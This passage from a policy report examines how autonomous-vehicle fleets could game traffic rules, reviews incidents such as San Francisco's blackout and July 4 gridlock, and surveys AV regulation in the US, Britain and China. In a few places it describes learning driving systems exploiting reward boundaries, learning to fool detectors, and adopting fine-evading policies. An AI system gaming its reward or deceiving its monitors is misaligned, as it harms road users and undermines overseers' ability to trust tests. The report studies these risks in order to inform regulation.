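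Cars can also misreport when they will reach a junction. If the junction serves cars in order of their reported arrival times, each car has a reason to report an early one. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a way of allocating times that removes this incentive, though this result is also theoretical. In practice, the junction could check each report when the car arrives and make a car that was late without good reason wait longer next time, but this would sometimes penalise a car that had been held up by a cyclist.

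### Splitting and pooling fleets

Rules that count vehicles or companies depend on how an operator counts them. The examples here are theoretical, with invented figures.

Suppose a city limits the delay that a fleet causes to an average of 40 seconds per car per hour. A company has 100 cars in the centre that each cause 60 seconds. If it adds 50 empty cars that drive around quiet suburbs, where they delay nobody, the average falls to 40. The fleet then complies, although it causes as much delay as before and uses more energy. The city could limit total delay instead, but that would also penalize a company for carrying more passengers. Delay per passenger trip is a better measure, though the city would need trip records, which raises privacy concerns.

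A company can also avoid rules for large fleets by splitting itself on paper. If special duties begin at 500 cars, an operator with 900 can register two firms with 450 each and run the same software in both.

Under other rules, companies can lower their tolls by combining. The correct toll on Pigou's fast road, for instance, is lower for larger companies. Two companies that each have 20 percent of the traffic owe 0.4 hours per car, but they would owe only 0.3 if they registered as one company with 40 percent. The discount makes sense if they then plan their routes together, but not if each still ignores the delay it causes the other's passengers.

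A regulator could define a fleet by who controls the routing, regardless of who the cars are registered to. It would then have to inspect contracts and software, and decide whether ten thousand private cars using the same navigation program count as one fleet.

### Fines as a running cost

A fine deters a company that cares only about profit if the expected fine exceeds the gain. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane to pick up a passenger, which saves the company 60 cents. The stop delays 20 drivers by 10 seconds each, and at €20 an hour their lost time is worth €1.11. The fine is €50, but officers catch only one such stop in 200, so the expected fine is 25 cents. The company gains 35 cents per stop on average and has no financial reason to change.

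Human drivers make the same calculation, but roughly. A fleet operator can estimate the chance of a fine on each street from its own records and use it to set every car's policy overnight. A learning system might arrive at the same policy without anyone choosing it, if its reward subtracts fines. This concern is also theoretical, and the pickup figures are invented.

The city could make the expected fine equal the harm by raising the fine to €222, or by requiring companies to hand over their cars' records, using them to catch every stop, and charging €1.11. The large fine would fall very unevenly, and the records would reveal where passengers go. An exact charge also in effect permits the violation for anyone willing to pay, which may be tolerable for blocking a lane but is a poor way to deal with running red lights. For dangerous violations, a regulator can restrict or suspend the whole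 fleet, though this would strand passengers who depend on it.

Counting repeat offences by company would make deliberate violations more expensive. The count has to be per kilometre, because a fleet that drives ten times as far will commit more offences even if it drives equally well.

### Congestion outside the measured area

If a city rewards fleet operators for traffic speed but measures it only on main roads, operators can gain by moving traffic onto side streets. Suppose an operator earns a bonus for keeping a main road fast and diverts 100 cars through a neighbourhood. A thousand drivers on the main road save 6 seconds each, or 100 minutes in total. The diverted cars lose 2 minutes each, or 200 minutes in total. The operator earns its bonus even though total travel time has risen by 100 minutes, not counting delays to people who live on the side streets.

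Pan and colleagues use a nearly identical example to explain errors of scope. Their experiment that measured speed only near the merge is the most direct evidence that a learning system will exploit such a boundary, though it covers one simulated merge, not a city.

Ramp lights create a similar problem, because a queue too long for the ramp spills onto the street behind it. The controller in *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) loses reward as the ramp queue grows and incurs a heavy extra penalty once the ramp is 90 percent full. According to the paper, this discourages spillback but doesn't rule it out. A hard limit would release cars whenever the ramp was full, even if that slowed the motorway.

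The broader countermeasure is to measure trips from door to door and include the streets around the official area. This takes more sensors or access to people's location data. A city could save money by moving temporary sensors around without announcing where, but its figures for each street would be less precise.

### Testing a fleet instead of a car

Tests of a single car usually measure crashes, hard braking and rule violations. The AV that stopped on the ramp might show none of these, and an examiner could attribute the stop to caution. The delay that one car causes may also be too small to detect. If it adds 0.01% to everyone's travel time, normal daily variation will hide the effect, but a thousand such cars could cause a substantial delay.

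Testing a single car also can't show what the dispatcher does. Random routing to win customers, for instance, works by moving much of a fleet at once. A fleet-level test would therefore run the company's routing and driving software together and measure at least four things.

| Measure | How to test it | A failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to others | Run the same traffic with and without the fleet and compare everyone else's trips | Human drivers lose time while the overall average improves |
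| The worst-off group | Compare trip times by ramp, district and type of road user, and include unfinished trips | A few cars never leave the ramp |
| Higher fleet shares | Repeat the test with the fleet at 1, 10, 25 and 50 percent of traffic | A harmless habit becomes harmful when many cars share it |
| Rival software | Mix the fleet with cars from other companies | Each fleet has learned a different rule about who goes first |

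Other people's delay needs a separate figure because an average over all cars can hide it, as it would have with the selfish AVs in Ingolstadt. Several fleet shares need testing because results at one don't predict results at another. In the river-crossing model, a selfish fleet slowed human drivers when it was small but sped them up when it was large. Tests also need to run past the first day, so that the simulated people have time to change their routes and to learn, for example, that cautious AVs will give way.

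Companies are unlikely to give rivals their code, but a neutral laboratory could run each company's software without showing it to the others. The laboratory would have to repeat the tests after major updates, because a more capable version may behave quite differently, as the larger networks did on the ramp. With three companies and four fleet shares, even a modest set of scenarios would require many runs.

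Companies would also have a reason to game the test itself. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad driving software automatically by comparing its actions with those of a version they trusted. In the on-ramp case, two of the three detectors they report rated a bad version as more suspect than an acceptable one only 53 and 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and the third did so 71 percent of the time. They warn that software trained against a detector may learn to fool it. A regulator could keep some test scenarios secret and replace them regularly, but this would make it harder for companies to prepare for the test or to challenge a result they thought was wrong.

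## What public roads have shown and who sets the rules

Large AV fleets have already faced some unplanned tests. A power cut darkened about a third of San Francisco in December 2025, and in July 2026 more than 100,000 people tried to leave a fireworks show there at the same time. Waymo's taxis blocked traffic on both nights. These events are evidence about real fleets, but they mostly involve cars that stopped, whereas most of the theory in the earlier sections is about moving cars that get in each other's way.

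### How large the fleets are

Waymo runs the largest American fleet. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and aims for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 a year later, according to a Semafor report relayed in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 of Waymo's cars are in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix (cited in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). Tesla has been catching up in Texas, where Tesla Mag counted 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 Waymos in the state's register on 11 November (*Robotaxi au Texas*, 2026), though a registered car isn't necessarily in service.

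California publishes more detail. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from the state's data that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. In the third quarter, its cars drove 33.3 million miles, 47.9 percent of them without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. That is about 3.9 empty miles per ride, compared with an average ride of 4.25 miles. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, sent cars to prepare new areas, or spread them less efficiently while freeway service was only partly restored. A race to reach passengers before a rival does would also produce empty miles, but the data aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

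In a 2026 policy analysis for the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, Truslow and Higgins estimate that in June 2025 Waymo provided about a fifth of ride-hailing trips in the part of San Francisco it served. They put its share at 6 percent in Phoenix, 4 percent in Austin and 2.4 percent in Los Angeles.

But ride-hailing is only a small part of all traffic. Truslow and Higgins also report that AVs drove 7 million miles in San Francisco in 2022, or 0.2 percent of the city's total, which implies a total of roughly 3.5 billion miles a year. Even if Waymo had driven all its Californian miles in San Francisco in the third quarter of 2026, its share of the city's traffic would have been about 4 percent. Splitting those miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles in proportion to fleet size gives about 2 percent, and the true figure is probably lower because the San Francisco fleet also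 serves the suburbs.

The current data therefore support Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski's judgement that there are still too few AVs to influence a city's routing much. In the river-crossing model, a selfish fleet gained by crowding the fast road when it made up a tenth of the traffic, and Psarou and colleagues found that AVs could disrupt their two-route network at a share of about 15 percent. Waymo plans to expand its total fleet fivefold. If San Francisco's fleet grew by the same factor, it would come close to those levels, but much of the growth will probably go to other cities.

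Even a small fleet can cause a lot of delay when its cars stop in the road. Suppose a car blocks a one-lane street for ten minutes while ten cars a minute arrive behind it. A queue of 100 cars builds up, and if 30 cars a minute can leave once the street is clear, the queue takes another five minutes to disappear. Added up over all the cars held up, the delay is 12.5 hours.

Counts of rides and miles don't show how much delay a fleet causes. To measure that, a city has to estimate what traffic would have been like without the fleet. San Francisco's transportation authority did this for Uber and Lyft in 2018, using a traffic model and observed speeds, and attributed to them about half of the growth in congestion between 2010 and 2016. The same method could work for AVs, but at 2 percent of traffic their effect might be too small to separate from other year-to-year changes.

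### What the safety figures cover

Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82 percent below the 3.77 that Waymo gives for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, Waymo reports a 95 percent reduction. At junctions, it counted 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the roughly 404 it would have expected from human drivers.

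Minor collisions have also become less frequent. Hubbard reports 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though the cars drove 18 percent farther. The state counts any contact, however slight.

A car that stops in a junction for ten minutes doesn't appear in these figures unless somebody hits it. Waymo's cars could therefore be much safer than human drivers and still obstruct traffic more often. The figures also don't show what would happen on a street where several companies' cars meet regularly, since Waymo has been by far the largest operator in most of the places where it collected them.

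### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some cars stood still while they waited.

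KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That is plenty on an ordinary day, since Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance just over once a minute on average in the third quarter of 2026. But suppose 100 requests arrived every minute. Even with all 70 operators on duty and each request taking a minute, 600 requests would be waiting after 20 minutes, and the next car would wait almost nine minutes.

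*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Many cars must have stopped more than once, because Waymo had only about 800 cars in the city in August 2025 and, by Bloomberg's estimate, just over 1,200 a year later. Some accounts took the data to mean more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is almost certainly wrong.

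SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand. At least three got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

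This was a correlated fault. The cars shared a rule about when to ask for help, the blackout triggered it in hundreds of places at once, and they all depended on the same group of people to answer. The cars delayed each other in the sense that each request lengthened the wait for the next, but their goals didn't conflict, and no car was waiting for another to go first.

Waymo may have had too little incentive to keep spare operators for a rare emergency, since it would pay for them every day while much of the benefit would go to people stuck behind its cars. But Waymo's explanation doesn't require such a motive. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had few cars, and it may have failed to adapt them as the fleet grew.

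Waymo apologized and updated the software on every car to include information about power cuts and to cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It also changed its staffing and emergency procedures. World Journal's *Waymo國慶日堵塞交通 掀新一輪無人車監管討論* reports that Waymo voluntarily suspended part of its San Francisco service when another power cut affected traffic lights on 18 July 2026. The suspension kept its cars out of the way, but it doesn't show that the new software can handle a large blackout.

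### The Fourth of July

For the 2026 fireworks, San Francisco moved the launch site from a barge near its best transit lines to the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no rail service nearby. The opinion piece *Lack of Good Transit is the Real Culprit* (Kucera, 2026) argues that this made a traffic jam almost inevitable. Shuttle buses were full and stuck in traffic 15 minutes before the show began. The city's director of streets, Viktoriya Wise, said afterwards that the transport system couldn't handle the number of people who came.

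Waymo's cars worsened the July 4 gridlock in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of them got stuck in the Presidio, the park at the southern end of the Golden Gate Bridge, and that some ran out of battery power and needed towing. City officials say tow trucks took hours to reach the cars because of the same congestion. Small (2026), in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, cites a New York Times account of people stuck behind Waymos for more than three hours.

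Waymo responded that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion and that its staff had worked with the city to clear the cars quickly (Gazetteer SF, *Take me Waymo, I'm home*). Uber blamed Waymo in a letter to the city (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*), but Uber competes with Waymo, and its own drivers were presumably in the same jam.

At least two kinds of failure overlapped that night. The crowd of private cars was the ordinary incentive problem of congestion. The Waymos stayed in the jam until some ran out of power, whereas a human driver who sees a jam forming can turn round or park. Their failure to leave looks like a correlated fault, since they had the same limitations and met the same conditions at the same time.

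Waymo may also have had a selfish reason to send so many cars into the area, because a large crowd means many fares and others would bear most of the delay. Nothing Waymo or the city has said shows that this happened. To check, the city would need Waymo's dispatch records showing how many cars entered the Presidio empty and whether the software kept sending them after traffic had stopped.

### Two cars at a junction

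The incident that looks most like the two-car waiting game happened in Miami Beach. Miami New Times describes a 21-second video of two empty Waymos stopped at a junction, apparently waiting for each other, while traffic builds up behind one of them. Then one of the Waymos turns right.

The standoff may have been a coordination problem between two copies of the same software. If so, it resolved itself, perhaps because one car measured its position slightly differently or because its software limits how long it waits before trying again. But the video doesn't show how the standoff began, so one car could have been waiting for a pedestrian or a remote operator. A Waymo can also get stuck with no other car involved. In the same county, one reached the edge of its service area and stopped diagonally across a causeway ramp, trapping its passenger for 45 minutes. The date of the junction video is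 unclear, and Waymo had not commented when the article appeared.

A cluster of Waymos in an Atlanta cul-de-sac is even harder to classify. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, mentions only that cars in Atlanta drove dangerously fast in circles. If a mapping error sent the cars into the street, it was a correlated fault. If Waymo used the street as a free place for empty cars to wait, it was an incentive problem, because the residents bore the nuisance. If the cars could not leave because each kept giving way to the others, it was a coordination problem. All three could produce the same scene, so the cars' records would be the best evidence.

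### Blocked emergency vehicles

In March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Four months later, the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to the major autonomous-vehicle developers about a pattern of such cases. According to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026), the letter described driverless cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognize flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and planned to meet with the developers to hear how they would fix it.

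In most of the cases NHTSA described, the cars failed to recognize what was happening around them. Each car failed at a different place and time, but they probably shared the same flaw, which would show up more often in a fleet of 20,000. An AV company gains almost nothing by blocking an ambulance, so these failures aren't a social dilemma. They aren't mainly a coordination problem either, although Hammond and colleagues showed that cars with different rules about which way to pull over could create one.

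A line of AVs can make such a fault worse. Sam Gebler, the president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first Waymo in a line can't determine what to do, those behind it stop as well and block the road. Training a car to recognize fire engines would fix the first car's fault but wouldn't necessarily help the others find a way around it when it stops.

### Who can make the rules

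In the United States, three levels of government share control over AVs. Truslow and Higgins explain that NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states decide who may run a driverless service and on what conditions. Cities enforce traffic laws and deal with stalled cars, but usually can't license or ban an operator. They depend heavily on good relations with the companies.

Standards bodies write definitions and methods that regulators and companies can adopt. For example, SAE International defines the levels of driving automation, and IEEE lists the assumptions a safety model must state. Their standards are binding only if a law or contract requires them.

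Operators decide everything else, including how long a car waits at a four-way stop, where empty cars go, and how many people answer the hotline. A law against blocking a junction applies to each car, but it doesn't determine which of two waiting cars should move. A company that owns both cars can decide this in its software, but if rival companies own them, someone has to persuade both to use the same rule. None of the bodies mentioned here has done so for ordinary encounters between AVs.

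### Rules in the United States

California regulates AVs through two agencies. Its Department of Motor Vehicles permits companies to test and operate driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission permits them to carry passengers and collects data on rides, miles and collisions. The state can also restrict or suspend a permit. San Francisco can complain to these agencies but can't overrule them. It sued the commission over AV permits in 2023. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) shows the mayor petitioning the state, with little authority of his own over AVs in the city.

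Since 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has required operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one dispatcher had waited more than 50 minutes. The law also lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its whole fleet out of an area. Police officers, who previously couldn't cite a car without a driver, can now issue the company a notice of noncompliance, which it must pass on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Unlike an ordinary traffic ticket, the notice carries no fixed fine.

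At the federal level, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021. It can also demand information and order a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect. For AVs, a recall often means a software update rather than a visit to a garage. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that Waymo issued a recall in 2026 after one of its cars encountered a flooded road in San Antonio. NHTSA doesn't write traffic tickets or decide how many AVs a city can have.

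Texas, which had fewer restrictions, changed its rules in 2026 to let the state revoke an operator's permission. Truslow and Higgins found that every state with early deployments revised its rules after seeing the cars in service.

Some of these rules concern how a single car drives, while others take account of what many cars do together.

| Rule | Who applies it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
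| Safety standards and recalls | NHTSA | How each car behaves, though one recall can change the whole fleet |
| Notices for traffic violations | Police and the state | The conduct of one car |
| Restricted or suspended permits | The state | The whole fleet, usually because of how its cars drive |
| Hotline answered in 30 seconds | California law | Whether the operator can cope with many calls at once |
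| Emergency exclusion areas | Emergency officials | All of the fleet's cars near an incident |
| Reports on rides, miles and collisions | California Public Utilities Commission | Fleet totals, but not the delay to other traffic |
| Tax on ride-hailing fares | San Francisco | Each paid ride, but not empty driving |

None of these rules limits how much a fleet adds to ordinary congestion. San Francisco's tax comes closest. The city charges 3.25 percent of the fare for a private ride and 1.5 percent for a shared one, in AVs as well as Uber and Lyft cars. The tax on a $20 private ride is 65 cents, whether the car drove one empty mile to the pick-up or five, and whether the ride was at 3 a.m. or at rush hour. A charge designed to reduce congestion would vary by time and place and would also count empty driving.

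One operator can answer occasional calls within 30 seconds, so the hotline rule matters most when many cars fail at once. An inspector who tests the line when few calls are coming in will learn little about how it would perform in a blackout.

### Britain and China

Britain has a single national law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. It makes a company answerable for how an authorized self-driving car drives and gives the government power to fine that company, require it to fix a problem, or suspend the car's authorization. Special inspectors can investigate incidents. The government planned to put most of the law into practice in the second half of 2027, but it planned to let companies run driverless taxi pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

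Local authorities have more influence under that scheme than in California. A taxi-like service needs consent from the area's taxi licensing body, which in London is Transport for London. The government must also consult emergency services and road authorities before it grants a permit. Those consulted could then raise a fleet's combined effect, for instance by asking where empty cars will wait, although the law sets no limit on the delay a fleet may cause.

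In China, cities have written many of the rules for driverless cars. Shenzhen's regulations, which took effect in August 2022, make a car's owner or manager responsible for traffic violations when there is no driver. Beijing introduced its own in April 2025. National agencies decide which models companies may sell, and oversee recalls and software updates. A city that both approves operators and manages traffic can link the two more easily than San Francisco can. But because rules differ between cities, a company may have to adapt its cars to each one.

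### Proposals for whole fleets

After the Fourth of July, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California to test operators before letting them deploy widely. According to News Anyway, he wants them to show that they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with local agencies, and handle traffic surges. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches, and would keep working with the city. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) describes a proposed federal bill by Representative Kevin Mullin on hotlines and training for first responders.

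Others would tie the requirements to fleet size. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), the AV safety experts Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman argue that operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. This makes sense for correlated faults, which can turn from a nuisance into an emergency when they stall a thousand cars instead of ten. The state would have to prevent companies from splitting a fleet on paper to stay below the limit. A ride-hailing driver quoted in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) proposed capping AVs at 5 percent of California's ride-hailing vehicles. The cap would protect drivers' jobs more directly than it would ease traffic, because a passenger who switches to a human-driven car uses just as much road.

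San Francisco tried a more local limit in October 2026. During Fleet Week, a naval festival, the city's transport agency kept robotaxis out of the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. for three days, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could still enter. The agency said it wanted to avoid congestion and keep pedestrians safe. It is unclear whether the city ordered the limit or Waymo agreed to it. The limit should prevent driverless cars from getting stranded in the area, but, like the cap, it won't reduce congestion if everyone who would have taken a Waymo takes an Uber instead.

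Truslow and Higgins want cities and companies to preserve hybrid networks, in which passengers book AVs and human-driven cars through the same app. A robotaxi company has to buy its cars in advance, so a fleet large enough for Friday night has too many cars on Tuesday morning. Human drivers can decide when to work as fares rise and fall. A smaller AV fleet could serve the steady demand, with human drivers covering the peaks.

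The best evidence for hybrid networks is how busy the self-driving cars are. In Austin, where passengers book Waymos through Uber, each one gave about 36 rides a day in mid-2025, compared with about 23 in Phoenix, 18 in San Francisco and 17 in Los Angeles. But Austin had only about 100 Waymos, and a small fleet can concentrate on the busiest places. In February 2026, passengers who took a Waymo there waited about 30 percent longer than those who took a human-driven Uber, and their trips took about 45 percent longer. Lyft, which would benefit from hybrid networks, paid for the Eno Center's research, although the center says it kept control over the findings. The argument for using human drivers at peak times is reasonable, but it doesn't show that hybrid networks reduce congestion, since those drivers add to traffic when the roads are fullest.

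### Should cities monitor routing software?

After their tests with learning cars, Psarou and colleagues called for tools to monitor and regulate how AVs choose routes. They also called for better simulations and careful deployment, so that companies find problems before their cars reach the street.

Without reading the software, a city could ask for a sample of trips that shows which route each car took, whether it carried a passenger, and how long other routes would have taken. From this, the city could see whether a fleet was sending empty cars into crowded streets or moving most of its traffic from one road to another at random. It couldn't always tell why a fleet chose its routes. In the river-crossing simulations, a small fleet meant to harm human drivers took the same route as one meant only to make short trips.

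Operators can object that trip records contain trade secrets, because they would show a rival where a company's customers are and how well it predicts demand. Hubbard notes that California already redacts the number of trips in each district from the data it publishes. The records could also reveal where individual passengers live. A regulator can deal with much of this by keeping the raw data confidential and publishing only totals. Secrecy is harder to justify for a stalled car on a public street, yet SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives wouldn't tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic during the blackout.

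Monitoring also costs money. AVs already record their routes, so collecting the data should be cheap for the companies, but a city would have to pay analysts to study it. Reporting duties can be harder on a new company with 50 cars than on Waymo, so it would help to apply them only to fleets above a certain size.

The objection that regulation would be premature is stronger. At about 2 percent of traffic, a fleet probably can't disrupt a city's routes, and Psarou and colleagues accept that a few AVs have a negligible effect. The predicted harm comes from simulated drivers and learning methods that no operator is known to use on public roads. Rules can also become outdated quickly. Truslow and Higgins point out that many draft laws assume one company owns the cars, runs the fleet and operates the app, which already doesn't fit the arrangement between Waymo and Uber in Austin.

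This is a good reason to wait before limiting how fleets choose their routes, but a weaker reason to put off collecting data. To find out whether a fleet with 10 percent of the traffic is slowing everyone else down, a city will need records from when the fleet was small. Waymo plans to have five times as many cars by the end of 2027, so cities may not have much time left to collect those records.
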